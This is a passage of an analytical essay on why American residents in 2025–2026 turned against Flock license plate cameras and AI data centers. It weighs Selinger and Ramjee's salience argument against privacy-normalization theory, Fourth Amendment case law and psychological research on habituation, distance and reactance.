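# Opposition to Flock Cameras and AI Data Centers as a Break in the Normalization of Surveillance

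## The essay, and what Flock cameras and AI data centers are

In 2025 and 2026, residents of many American towns turned against license plate cameras and AI data centers. The cameras photograph passing vehicles and record where and when each plate went by. Flock Safety runs the best-known network. An AI data center is a large building full of computers that train or run AI models. Opponents filled council meetings that normally draw almost nobody, went to court and lobbied legislatures, and some people vandalized cameras. Neither technology was new, so the question is why so many people objected now, after living near them for years.

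Selinger and Ramjee (2026) published the essay *Americans Shrugged Off Surveillance. Then Came Flock and Data Centers* in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 17 September. They asked why people across the political spectrum were resisting these two technologies when Americans had already given up so much privacy and autonomy to tech companies. They attributed the resistance to salience, meaning that the harms became visible enough that people grew less willing to put up with them.

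Evan Selinger is a professor of philosophy at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Divya Ramjee is an assistant professor of criminal justice there, according to RIT's notice of the essay. "On the Right to Obscurity", which Selinger wrote with Woodrow Hartzog, argues for what RIT (2026) describes as a legally protected right to obscurity. The essay's account of how people get used to surveillance also draws on earlier work by Selinger, Hartzog and Johanna Gunawan. Selinger and Ramjee therefore applied an existing theory to the events of 2026, and how well it fits those events needs checking.

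### The argument

The essay's reasoning runs through four claims:

1. Americans had accepted a great deal of surveillance. They complained about each invasive technology and then let it become ordinary, partly because each step cost them only a little privacy (a "nick").
2. The harms of Flock cameras and data centers then became salient, and this drove the delays and bans of data centers, the vandalism of cameras and the cancellation of Flock contracts.
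3. Populist anger explains some of this but not all. By "aggrieved populism" the authors mean resentment of a powerful tech industry that government favors and that imposes its products on ordinary people. In their view it accounts for the frustration at not being consulted, and leaves open why these particular harms became so visible.
4. Acceptance of invasive technology can therefore be reversed.

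"Accepted" could mean that people approve of a practice or that they are resigned to it. Normalization is the process by which people come to see a practice they once found objectionable as ordinary and acceptable. But Selinger and Ramjee also write that Americans "largely complain and shrug", and people who do that may not approve of the practice but put up with it because resistance looks pointless. If most Americans were resigned, the events of 2026 show people finding a way to act on an old grievance, whereas if most had come to approve, the events show people changing their minds. The second is a bigger claim and harder to prove.

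Salience is how visible and pressing an issue is to people when they judge or act. It differs from the size of the harm, since a camera can record a driver's movements for years without the driver noticing it. It also differs from opposition, as a vote in League City, a suburb of Houston, shows. The city held an advisory vote on its plate readers on 3 November 2026, after a campaign season in which Texans had discussed Flock widely. Percival (2026) reported unofficial results in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*, with 25,436 people voting against the cameras and 21,673 voting for them. The issue was about as salient there as a local issue gets, yet 46% of voters still wanted to keep the system. Attention therefore can't be the whole mechanism, and what people see when they start paying attention must also matter, along with what they already value.

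### Plate readers and data centers

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera that photographs passing cars and uses software to read their plates. The system stores each sighting with its time and place, often along with the car's make, color and other features. It also checks each plate against a hot list of wanted vehicles and alerts police to a match. Sightings that don't match stay in the database for a retention period, during which officers can search them. Although a single sighting reveals little, many together form a travel history, which is more detailed where cameras are closer together. Crawford (2025), a technology writer, described a city where some districts have a reader at every intersection with a traffic signal, enough to locate a driver to within about four blocks, and where the data stays on file for a year. Flock, founded in 2017 and based in Georgia, sells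 such cameras to police and homeowners associations. It has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026).

A data center holds rows of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. It needs electricity to run them and, often, water to cool them. Data centers have existed for decades, but their scale has recently grown. The Stratos Project, among the largest of its kind, would put some 60 buildings on a 40,000-acre site in a rural valley in Utah. At its projected capacity it would draw 9 gigawatts, twice the electricity the whole state now uses, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*. By comparison, Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, according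 to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Stratos would draw 450 times that power threshold. Construction can bring in hundreds or thousands of workers, but according to Gizmodo's *The One Big Issue That Connects the Data Center and Flock Backlash*, a finished facility typically employs fewer than 100 people.

Of the two, only Flock cameras are used to watch people. An AI data center may process surveillance data, but its neighbors mostly worry about electricity bills, water or noise. So it is not obvious that both belong in one argument about surveillance, and writers who combine them usually do so for one of two reasons.

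One link between the cameras and the data centers is AI. Flock uses it to recognize vehicles, and data centers supply the computing for AI in general. The journalist David Dayen makes this connection, but the technical link is weak. In a social media post, *Flock is not the reason for more data centers*, Sidhu (2026) estimated that the computing for all of Flock's plate reads takes less than 0.1% of one data center, out of more than 4,000 in the country. That is a rough figure from a post defending the company, but even if it were too low by a factor of a hundred, Flock would need less than a tenth of one data center. Blocking a data center also does nothing to the cameras on a town's roads. People connect the two because they see both as local signs of the same industry.

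The other ground is imposition, where the two are more alike. A driver can leave a phone at home or decline to use an app, but the law requires a license plate, and Coin Center's *Flock is different* argues that this leaves no meaningful way to avoid the cameras without legal protection. Neighbors of proposed data centers have been powerless in a different way. Gizmodo describes developers who had council members sign non-disclosure agreements that barred the members from telling residents what was coming. Will Lawrence, a congressional candidate in Michigan whom Dayen quotes, appeals to an American "suspicion to arbitrary authority, from big business and big government." Merchant (2026), in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, adds glasses with AI built in and treats the backlash to all three as mass opposition to big tech.

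Flock cameras and data centers are also both physical. Weinstein (2026) points out in *Why data centers are such a potent symbol* that most technology infrastructure is barely visible, while data centers are very visible. Flock's cameras stand on poles along the roads people drive every day. This fits the salience explanation, since a tracking cookie has no physical site where people can protest. The data center protests also have a place in the essay's argument, because Selinger and Ramjee write about lost "privacy and autonomy" together. A fight over a data center can be evidence about whether people will go on accepting technology that others choose for them, which is a question of autonomy, but it is weak evidence about whether they will go on accepting being watched.

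### Timeline, 2025 to December 2026

- 2025: Denver's council unanimously rejects a Flock contract and Austin declines to renew one, decisions that Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union recounts. Texas authorities consult Flock data in an abortion investigation, according to Live Science's *Cameras have quietly appeared in thousands of US cities*.
- February 2026: Amazon publicly drops a plan to link its Ring cameras with Flock's systems, as Carter (2026), in *America's surveillance problem is much bigger than Flock*, recalls.
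- April 2026: A funding round values Flock at $8.4 billion. The Nation (2026) counts more than 30 cities where Flock contracts have ended since the start of 2025.
- June 2026: Hundreds of people attend a planning board meeting in Tonawanda, New York, over a proposed data center.
- August 2026: Activists begin a national week of action against plate readers on the 16th, an event that Pressing Issues' *What the Flock?* sets beside the movement against data centers.
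- September 2026: Protesters in Salem, Oregon, call on the 8th for a three-year moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on new data centers. The essay appears on the 17th. A US Senate subcommittee schedules a hearing on Flock for the 23rd.
- October 2026: Flock reduces its staff by 18% through voluntary departures.
- 3 November 2026: Voters favor limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, and League City votes against its plate readers.
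- December 2026: Flock announces on the 2nd that it will lay off about 28% of its remaining staff, as Primack (2026), in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, reported. Two days later comes news that Fresno, California, will keep its plate readers and change vendors, in DeFlock The USA's *Fresno Keeps License Plate Cameras, Switches Vendors* (2026).

Estimates of the number of lost contracts vary. By late September, De Dora and Villegas Bravo put it at more than 130 cities in 20 states, citing the activist group DeFlock, while Carter wrote that same month only of "dozens of jurisdictions". The Nation's April figure may rest on yet another way of counting. The number has clearly risen, but a fourfold rise in five months is possible, not established.

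The ballot record is also lopsided, with 41 data center contests in November but few votes on plate readers. *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, mentions "a couple" of communities that put plate readers to a vote. Most of the electoral evidence for a revolt therefore concerns data centers, which do not watch people.

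### What would count as a break

Whether any of this opposition is a break in normalization depends on what counts as a break. Delays are the easiest kind to find. In October, the council of Lincoln Park, Michigan, had the city's Flock cameras covered with black plastic bags while it considered what to do about them. In November, three places in Maine voted for six-month moratoriums on data centers. Such measures postpone a decision and can be reversed.

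A changed attitude would matter more, but it is harder to observe. League City had no earlier vote to compare with this one, so the totals don't show how many residents had recently turned against the cameras and how many had always disliked them. Repeated surveys are better evidence of change. Selinger and Ramjee cite one by Gallup and Bentley University in which the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. That is a real shift in opinion about AI, but a person can come to distrust chatbots without thinking about license plate cameras.

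Another category is a lasting limit on surveillance, meaning a rule that still binds after people stop paying attention. It deserves its own category because, in Crawford's account, police and city governments start a monitoring program, wait out the controversy, and then keep data longer and share it more widely once the public has moved on. A delay or a change in public mood therefore doesn't protect anyone for long. Many of the year's victories also fall short of a lasting limit on surveillance. Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, but De Dora and Villegas Bravo point out that police can export the data and keep it longer. The five complete bans on data centers that voters passed in November may well last, but they restrict construction rather than surveillance. And a city that ends its contract with Flock can buy plate readers from another company, as Fresno has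 decided to do, with one condition.

A change in attitude is enough to support the essay's conclusion that acceptance of surveillance can be reversed. Reducing surveillance requires a lasting limit, and a city can go years after attitudes change without adopting one.

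## How people get used to being watched

Selinger and Ramjee's account of why Americans put up with so much surveillance comes largely from *Privacy Nicks*, a 2024 law article that Selinger wrote with Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, and Johanna Gunawan, then a doctoral student in computer science at Northeastern University. *Privacy Nicks* argues that people get used to surveillance through many small losses of privacy, and that American law speeds this up because judges decide what counts as a privacy violation partly by asking what people already expect. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan wrote that privacy law permits whatever people can learn to tolerate, and that "we are on track to tolerate everything."

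If people get used to being watched, as this theory holds, a revolt against license plate cameras is unlikely. So it matters how people are meant to get used to it, and how good the evidence is that they do.

### Nicks and chops

The paper uses the legal scholar Neil Richards's definition of privacy as the degree to which human information is neither known nor used. Because privacy is a matter of degree under this definition, people can lose it a little at a time. A privacy nick is a use of technology that exposes people a little more but carries little risk of immediate harm, such as a summer camp's use of facial recognition to sort photos for parents. A privacy chop exposes people enough to create a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk of harm, as when a stalker identifies a victim with a face search engine. The word "nick" alludes to death by a thousand cuts, and "chop" to one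 swift stroke of a blade.

A nick usually lowers the cost of watching less than a chop does, departs less from what people expect, gives the watchers less power, and affects fewer people or affects them less severely. The paper's longest examples are Clearview AI, a company that copied more than three billion images of faces from the internet and let police search them, and Ring, Amazon's line of camera doorbells.

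| Question | Clearview AI (a chop) | Ring doorbells (a nick) |
|---|---|---|
| How much cheaper does watching become? | Much: police can identify a stranger from a photograph | Much: video of a street is quick and cheap to collect |
| How far does it depart from what people expect? | Far: the public knew of no such database before January 2020 | Little: security cameras were familiar and the doorbells spread slowly |
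| How much power do the watchers gain? | Much: police gain it over anyone with a photo online | Much: Amazon worked with police departments |
| How many people does it affect? | Possibly billions | Millions of customers, and whoever passes their doors |

Ring looks like a chop on three of the four questions, but Hartzog and colleagues still treat it as a nick because it never shocked anybody. They call the questions rough heuristics and don't require a nick to be minor in every respect. This flexibility is reasonable in a guide meant to help lawmakers notice small losses, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a technology counts as a nick partly because few people were alarmed by it, the claim that nicks meet little resistance is partly true by definition.

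Plate readers are much like Ring. They make tracking cheap, give police considerable power and reach almost every driver, but they look like ordinary traffic equipment and arrived gradually. By the test applied to Ring, they counted as a nick for as long as most people ignored them.

Whether a loss of privacy is a nick or a chop also depends on who is in the car. "Privacy Nicks" acknowledges that one person's nick can be another's chop, and that the burden falls unevenly by race, gender, sexual identity and ability. A camera's record of a license plate may do almost no harm to a commuter, but it can endanger a woman under investigation over an abortion, as in the 2025 Texas case. The people who got used to being watched may therefore be those who had the least to fear from it.

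### What watching costs

The distinction is based on obscurity, an idea Hartzog and Selinger had developed earlier. Obscurity is the privacy people have because finding out about them takes time, money and labor. Others can see someone running errands across town, but learning the whole route would take unusual effort. People rely on obscurity without thinking about it. For instance, they lower their voices in a restaurant because that is normally enough to stop strangers from listening.

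Obscurity is fragile because the law seldom protects it. Hartzog and colleagues rely on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who pointed out that legislators see no need to forbid what is already impractical. Nobody needed a rule against identifying every stranger in a crowd when people had only their memories to do it with. Once a machine can do it, the practical barrier is gone and there is no legal one to replace it.

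In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another. This rule had little effect on most drivers' privacy when following a car for a month meant paying officers to sit behind it. Cheap cameras greatly increased that effect, though no court changed the rule. Coin Center contrasts an officer who photographs one car leaving a suspected drug deal with a network that has cameras on every corner, has no limit on how long it keeps the images, and shares them across jurisdictions. In both cases police photograph a car in public, but only in the first do they have to decide that this particular car is worth photographing.

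As surveillance gets cheaper, people lose their obscurity gradually, with no obvious point at which to object. The paper concedes that nobody has a method for determining when they have lost too much of it.

Small losses of privacy can add up to a large one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of ten new technologies removes 5% of whatever privacy people have left. After the tenth, 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, remains. People have lost about 40% of their original privacy, though no single step felt that large. The losses even shrink in absolute terms, from 5 points of the original 100 at the first step to about 3 at the tenth.

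If a rule forbids any step that removes more than 10% of people's privacy, its effect depends on which baseline judges use. If they measure each step against the level just before it, they find a 5% loss every time and never intervene. If they measure against the starting level, they intervene at the third step, when the total loss reaches 14%.

Real losses of privacy aren't measured in percentages, and they aren't equal or independent. This arithmetic may also understate the loss from plate readers. Ten losses of 5% come to 40% here, less than their sum of 50%, but ten sightings of a car can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone.

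Similarly, Hartzog and colleagues speculate that Americans would probably have rejected closed-circuit cameras and facial surveillance if both had been introduced at once. Instead, the cameras came first. They draw on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh to explain why that order matters. In his account, a town buys ordinary cameras under sensible restrictions, the price of adding face recognition falls, and opponents then have to argue against a cheap upgrade to equipment the town already owns. Hartzog and colleagues consider this progression likely, but they accept that people can stop it by weakening whatever drives it.

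### How the legal threshold moves

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable government searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have mostly used a two-part test to decide what counts as a search. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable (Sundquist, 2023, *Surveillance Normalization*). Katz made his calls from a closed phone booth, which people in 1967 regarded as a place to talk privately. Government agents therefore violated his rights when they listened in without a warrant.

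The trouble, on the *Privacy Nicks* account, is that surveillance changes the expectations by which judges measure it. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A new technology exposes people slightly more than before. Nobody can show a serious injury, so courts find nothing to remedy.
2. People click "I agree", or simply go out in public, and courts take this as giving up their claim to privacy.
3. The technology spreads. Judges look at each use separately and compare it with the practice just before it, so every extension looks minor.
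4. People stop expecting the privacy they have lost.
5. The next time a judge asks what people reasonably expect, the answer is less than it used to be, and a more intrusive technology can pass.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had pointed a thermal imaging device at a house to look for signs of marijuana growing. The majority called this a search, in part because such devices were not "in general public use". Justice Stevens objected that, by this reasoning, the protection would disappear once many people owned the device, just when the threat to privacy would be greatest. Decades earlier, the law professor Anthony Amsterdam had imagined a government abolishing the expectation of privacy just by announcing on television every half hour that it was watching everyone.

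When courts wait for public attitudes toward a new technology to settle, the companies that sell it help shape those attitudes in the meantime. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* (Tokson and Waldman, 2021) describes judges who decline to rule on a technology until its place in society is clear. While they wait, police can use it, and the companies keep designing and marketing their products in ways that encourage people to share data.

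But the threshold can also move up. The government lost both *Katz* and *Kyllo*. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to records of where a cell phone has been, although by then almost everyone carried one. Orin Kerr, another law professor, calls this pattern equilibrium adjustment, in which courts tighten the rules to restore the old balance when technology gives police significantly more power. Hartzog and colleagues answer that this is impossible under current law, a claim that is hard to reconcile with *Carpenter*. Their better reply is that judges sometimes respond to large losses of privacy but almost never to small ones, so the five steps above still hold for small losses.

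Norms can also recover. Tokson and Waldman point to smoking, where early laws limiting where people could smoke changed what the public found acceptable and made stricter laws easier to pass. A modest limit on plate readers might work the same way. Hartzog and colleagues have more confidence in outright bans, which don't weaken as people get used to surveillance.

### The psychology of habituation

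A legal test based on expectations of privacy weakens only if those expectations fall. The argument that they do fall relies on psychology, where the evidence is thinner.

*Normalizing Surveillance* (Selinger and Rhee, 2021) describes two ways people get used to being watched. In "unexceptional habituation," people meet surveillance so often that they stop thinking about it, much as they no longer think about using GPS. In "favorably disposed normalization," routine exposure leads people to see surveillance as acceptable or even desirable. People who have merely stopped noticing cameras may still object to them if a reason comes up, while people who have come to like them would have to change their minds first. The 2026 backlash would therefore be quite surprising if the public had come to favor surveillance, but not if it had only stopped thinking about it.

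People may come to approve of surveillance through the mere exposure effect. The psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that repeated exposure to something tends to make people like it more, even when they learn nothing new about it. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of people who come to prefer the strangers sitting next to them to the strangers across the room. They also cite the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a false claim makes it seem more believable.

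It is doubtful that mere exposure applies well to plate readers. A driver who passes the same camera every morning may grow comfortable with it, but the driver doesn't see what happens to the pictures or who later searches them, so there is little to become familiar with. Mere exposure might explain why people tolerate the cameras but are still unprepared for a news story about the database.

The other route is through what people consider normal. *Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2017) reports four studies of how people make that judgment. The researchers asked participants about everyday quantities, such as how many hours of television people watch in a day, how many would be ideal and how many are normal. Participants put the average at about four hours and the ideal at about two and a half. People combine their sense of what is typical with their sense of what is ideal, so the amount they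 consider normal differs from the average, as Bear and Knobe explained in *Caught in the normalisation trap* (Gulf News). An earlier set of three experiments, *Folk Judgments of Normality*, had also suggested this.

In a related experiment, researchers described an invented hobby called "flubbing" and varied both how long people supposedly spent on it and how good it was to spend that long. The amounts that came to participants' minds roughly matched the product of how common and how good each amount was, so an amount had to be both to come readily to mind.

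Selinger and Rhee concluded from this research that the spread of a practice can by itself make it seem more normal, and that people feel less uneasy about conduct they think is normal. A person who considers Facebook unethical but normal has less reason to quit than one who considers it unethical and strange. If the same is true of surveillance, each new camera slightly weakens people's motive to object to the next one.

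But if people judge what is normal partly by what is good, as these findings suggest, then learning that police have misused a camera network should make it seem less normal, even as the number of cameras grows. Sheer numbers would do most to normalize a technology where people know little about how anyone uses it. All of these experiments concern things like television and made-up hobbies, however. None of the participants were under surveillance, and the researchers did not track their attitudes over years.

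Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that "questions remain about whether" favorably disposed normalization exists, how common it is, how deep it goes and whether it carries over from one setting to another. They call for studies that track the same people over a long period, but argue that lawmakers shouldn't wait for the results, since by then normalization may have gone too far. That is a defensible argument for precaution, but it isn't evidence that people have come to approve of surveillance.

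Selinger had been more confident in the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Lecture on April 28th, 2021*, which held that results in moral psychology support the claim that widespread surveillance "typically will lead people to become favorably disposed towards it". Sundquist drew on psychological studies to warn that monitoring during the COVID-19 pandemic could get the public used to government surveillance in general, and perhaps even make people favor it. The 2024 article's caution is easier to defend than either claim, and it weakens the premise of the 2026 essay, because nobody can show that Americans stopped approving of surveillance without first showing that they had come to approve of it.

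### Acceptance or resignation

People who stop objecting to surveillance may have given up without ever approving of it. Hartzog and colleagues don't clearly distinguish approval from resignation. They write that "With acclimation comes resignation", as though one followed from the other. But at a council meeting, a person who approves of plate readers will defend them, while a resigned person will stay home until she thinks she can win.

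The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this attitude "digital resignation" and argue that companies encourage it. *Privacy Nicks* describes behavior that fits this idea, such as people agreeing to terms they haven't read, and couldn't read for every app they use, because the alternative is to go without. It notes that people who seem indifferent may not be, and that it is reasonable to tolerate calmly what one believes one can't control. It also describes how resignation might turn into something closer to approval. A user who dislikes Facebook's data collection but feels unable to leave can ease the discomfort of acting against her values by deciding that privacy is dead anyway, or that it was overrated.

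The spread of a technology doesn't show which attitude people have toward it. Aradau and McCluskey (2021) observe in *Making Digital Surveillance Unacceptable?* that governments extended and legalized mass surveillance despite extensive criticism and campaigns by civil liberties groups. The spread of plate readers is especially weak evidence of consent, because nobody asks drivers whether they want to be photographed.

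People who buy a doorbell camera do so voluntarily, but they are mostly agreeing to watch other people. Hartzog and colleagues reason that Ring could not have grown as it did, with more than 1.4 million doorbells sold in 2020, if the product had alarmed people. Those sales don't measure what neighbors and delivery drivers think of being recorded. Paik, Mays and Katz (2022) similarly noted in *Invasive Yet Inevitable?* that face and fingerprint scanning products were becoming popular while researchers still knew little about how the public saw the privacy risks.

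Still, some of the acceptance was real. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey that Hartzog and colleagues cite, more than half of US adults trusted law enforcement to use facial recognition responsibly. That kind of trust is closer to approval than to resignation. News of police misconduct could also destroy it, whereas resigned people had no such trust to lose. The 46% of League City voters who wanted to keep their plate readers after months of argument weren't merely resigned either.

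The Americans who seemed to shrug off surveillance probably included people who approved of it, people who trusted the police without much thought, people who hadn't noticed the cameras, and people who objected but saw no point in saying so. No one knows the relative sizes of these groups before 2025, so it is risky to describe the backlash as a change in national opinion.

### The forecast about plate readers

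Hartzog and colleagues wrote that people once found security cameras wildly invasive but now find them unremarkable. They wrote that society was "currently pushing back against license plate readers", but that the technology was on pace to follow the same course of widespread deployment. The sentence about plate readers already appears in a March 2023 draft, a year before the *Washington University Law Review* published the final version.

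As a forecast about deployment, this has held up well. The Nation put Flock's network at nearly 90,000 cameras in April 2026, and De Dora and Villegas Bravo put it above 120,000 in September. The two counts may not include the same equipment, but they don't suggest that the network was shrinking while cities cancelled contracts. Laperruque (2026), in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow Even More*, described a public reckoning in August, with Congress considering cuts to funding, but still warned of further spread.

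The sentence has done worse as a forecast about attitudes. Its comparison with security cameras implied that the pushback would fade as plate readers multiplied, but by 2026 the pushback had grown much stronger. The sentence also counts against the essay's title, because if people were already pushing back in early 2023, they had not shrugged off plate readers in the first place. The backlash may then be less a reversal of normalization than a sign that it was never complete.

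Selinger is an author of both works, and the later one is more hopeful. In 2024 he and his colleagues concluded that a slow and irreversible loss of privacy was inevitable unless the law confronted nicks. In 2026 Selinger and Ramjee presented the resistance as evidence that normalization isn't inevitable. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one allowed that the law could prevent the loss. But that depended on lawmakers and judges, and in 2026 much of the pressure came from residents.

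The essay keeps the theory's idea that people trade privacy away when the benefit is immediate and the harm is abstract, and that each small trade makes them less sensitive to the cumulative loss. It also proposes that people who have settled into a new baseline give more weight to new harms that are immediate and concrete than to distant, abstract benefits. This makes resistance possible, because a camera near someone's house is concrete, while a promised fall in crime may seem abstract.

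This addition is hard to reconcile with the 2024 article, which described a cycle in which small intrusions (nicks) prepare people for a large one (a chop), the chop becomes the new baseline, and the next chop meets less resistance. The addition implies that getting used to surveillance can instead make people quicker to object. Both could be true of different technologies, depending on whether the harm seems concrete to people. But unless someone can tell in advance which harms will, the combined theory fits opposition and indifference equally well.

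The history of camera glasses shows that neither a backlash nor the calm after it settles whether the public will accept a technology. When Google introduced Glass, which had a built-in camera, in 2013, the public mocked and resisted it, and the product eventually disappeared. Hartzog and colleagues called this a short-lived victory, since no law followed and other companies' later smart glasses met with "more hype than horror". They concluded that a backlash without legal limits only postpones acceptance. By late 2026, people were objecting to camera glasses again, along with Flock cameras and data centers.

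## How attention can turn tolerance into resistance

Selinger and Ramjee explain both the years of indifference and the backlash that followed with a single bias, the tendency to give more weight to what is near and concrete than to what is distant and abstract. People accept a technology while its benefits are near and its harms remote, and resist it once the harms come near.

### One bias, two verdicts

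Selinger and Ramjee describe three aspects of normalization: people trade privacy for a near benefit, settle into a new baseline and grow less sensitive to the total loss. The bias toward near benefits can lead to opposite decisions, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a household counts immediate effects at full value and later effects at a quarter. A doorbell camera offers 4 units of convenience now and 10 units of harm later. The harm feels like 2.5, so the household buys the camera. A plate reader at the end of the street causes 4 units of unease now and is expected to bring 10 units of public safety later. The safety feels like 2.5, so the household objects, though its weights haven't changed.

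The household got both decisions wrong by its own full accounting, because each time it neglected the larger quantity. A revolt that starts this way is poor evidence that people have grasped the true size of the harm. The same bias could lead a town to remove cameras that were worth having.

The baseline probably matters because people stop noticing benefits as well as costs. Residents of a town with fifty plate readers take for granted whatever safety the cameras provide. A fifty-first camera adds little noticeable benefit, but residents can see the new pole.

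If each small intrusion dulls people's sense of the total, it is harder to see how a revolt starts. Selinger and Ramjee argue that new cameras along roads, near shops and close to homes make people aware of the network behind them, an expansion they call "viscerally jarring". They add that the promise of safety pales beside documented cases in which police abused the system or acted on wrong information. But residents could be objecting to either the newest camera or the whole network. Moving a camera two streets away may satisfy someone who objects to having it outside her house, but it won't satisfy someone who objects to the network.

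### Psychological distance

The essay appears to rely on *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, for its claim that near costs outweigh distant benefits. Psychological distance is how far something is from a person's own here and now. An event can be distant because it is years off, is far away, happens to strangers, or may never happen. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about something the more distant it is in any of these ways.

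This can change what people think of a policy. *The Pros and Cons of Temporally Near and Distant Action* (2004) reports experiments in which participants came up with more arguments for a public policy, and fewer against it, when they expected it to start further in the future. The essay describes a similar reversal. People associate a plate reader program with public safety when it is a year away, then think of its drawbacks when the poles go up.

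Construal level theory differs from the older idea of time discounting, in which an outcome loses value as it moves further into the future, quickly at first and then more slowly. Trope and Liberman argued in *Temporal Construal* that distance can also make something look better or worse, depending on how it sounds in the abstract. "Helping another person" sounds better than handing a dollar to a homeless person in the subway late at night, so the act should appeal more from a distance. "Cheating" sounds worse than peeking at a neighbor's exam, so peeking should appeal less from a distance.

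People could come to like plate readers more or less as the cameras get closer. If the abstract description that comes to mind is "public safety", they should like the cameras less. If it is "mass surveillance", they should mind them less, because a small camera on a pole looks harmless by comparison. We can't tell from the theory which description people had in mind in 2024.

Research on time discounting also supports the essay only partly. Trope and Liberman cite studies in which people discounted future financial losses less steeply than future gains. If that holds for surveillance, distant harms should lose less weight than distant benefits. This fits residents who dismiss a promised fall in crime, but it makes their earlier indifference to the harms harder to explain.

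Construal level theory also has a more basic problem. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) tested its core assumption in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The study measured whether people describe actions more by their purpose, and less by their concrete steps, when the actions are psychologically distant. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers support the theory.

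| Kind of distance | Original experiment | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No direct original | 0.03 |
| Social | No direct original | −0.27 |

The social result was the opposite of what the theory predicted, but it disappeared when the researchers corrected for how positive the answer options sounded. Most participants were young, with an average age under 22, and the researchers tested only how abstractly people think, not what they prefer or do. The finding about policies could therefore still be right, but the theory behind it has lost much of its support. Selinger and Ramjee could drop the theory without weakening their argument much, since it is common sense that people care more about a camera at the end of their own street than about one across the country.

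Caring more doesn't always lead to action, though. Many researchers have proposed making climate change feel closer to get people to act, but *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of Pacific Crest Trail hikers affected by wildfires, notes little evidence that this works on its own. Having a camera near home may likewise not be enough to turn someone's unease into opposition.

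### Reactance, and whether the decision is still open

Reactance is the motive to resist that people experience when they feel someone is taking away a freedom. Selinger and Ramjee use it in discussing populist anger, to explain why people act when they feel companies are imposing AI on them. Their source appears to be a 1975 chapter by the psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm, who combined reactance with learned helplessness, the tendency to stop trying after repeated failure. In Wortman and Brehm's model, people who expect to have control fight for it at first but give up if they keep failing.

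The essay uses the part about fighting, but the part about giving up is just as relevant. It could explain why Americans complained about surveillance but accepted it for so long. It also implies that opponents will eventually go quiet if their town council keeps renewing its contract over their objections. However, the sociologist Thoits describes a continuing debate, with inconsistent experimental results, over whether uncontrollable stress makes people give up or try harder.

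In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons tested whether people's response to a restriction depends on how final it is. In one experiment, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some were told that the new limits were certain to take effect, and others that they might not. Participants who thought a restriction was certain viewed it more favorably than a control group did, and valued the freedom they were losing less. Those who thought it might still fail viewed it less favorably than the control group and valued the freedom more. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that there is no point in fighting something you can't change, whereas a chance of winning makes people want the freedom more.

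Later experiments come closer to testing salience itself. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) varied whether participants' attention was on the restrictive side of a policy. Participants turned against a policy only when they noticed the restriction and had the mental capacity to think about it. Otherwise they reacted favorably, even when the researchers pointed out the restriction but kept their minds busy with something else. This is good evidence that attention can turn acceptance into opposition even though the policy stays the same. It also suggests that a headline someone reads while distracted may have little effect.

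Unlike speed limits, plate readers don't forbid anything. So reactance applies only if people think of traveling without a record as a freedom, and some people probably never have thought of it that way.

If they do think of it that way, the experiments with speed limits help explain why they fight Flock in particular. Drivers can't avoid the cameras because, as Coin Center points out, the law requires a plate. On its own, that should encourage people to accept the cameras. But a city's contract with Flock isn't final, because the council can end it. Stanley recounts that Richmond, Virginia, cut off a federal agency's access to its plate data after learning that the agency had made immigration-related searches without telling the city. Federal agencies also buy phone location data from brokers without a warrant, as The Nation notes, but city councils don't vote on those purchases.

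Still, councils could have refused plate readers years earlier, so their power to refuse can't explain the timing of the opposition. Denver's mayor said that the environment in 2025 was "much different than when the pilot began in early 2024". The experiments suggest that opposition needs both attention and a decision that people think they can still change. Before 2025, people in many towns thought they could still change the decision but weren't paying attention to it.

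### Finding out that others object

Someone who dislikes the cameras and knows the council could remove them may still stay home if she thinks nobody agrees with her. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people in a group privately object to something but wrongly believe the others accept it. The essay cites Miller's (2023) research review, *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, for this idea.

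One of the earliest examples comes from a survey of American college students that Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz published in 1931. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them because they thought most other members objected. Something similar may have kept Prohibition in place. Its supporters tried to suppress opinion polls, and when a poll showed how many people opposed the ban, support for it collapsed.

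Telling people what others really think can change how they act. Miller describes an experiment in which college students discussed drinking on campus and learned what their peers really thought of it. They drank less afterward, especially those most open to social influence. *Misperceived Norms About Diversity and Inclusion* reports that Americans became more supportive of diversity, and behaved more inclusively, after learning how many others supported it.

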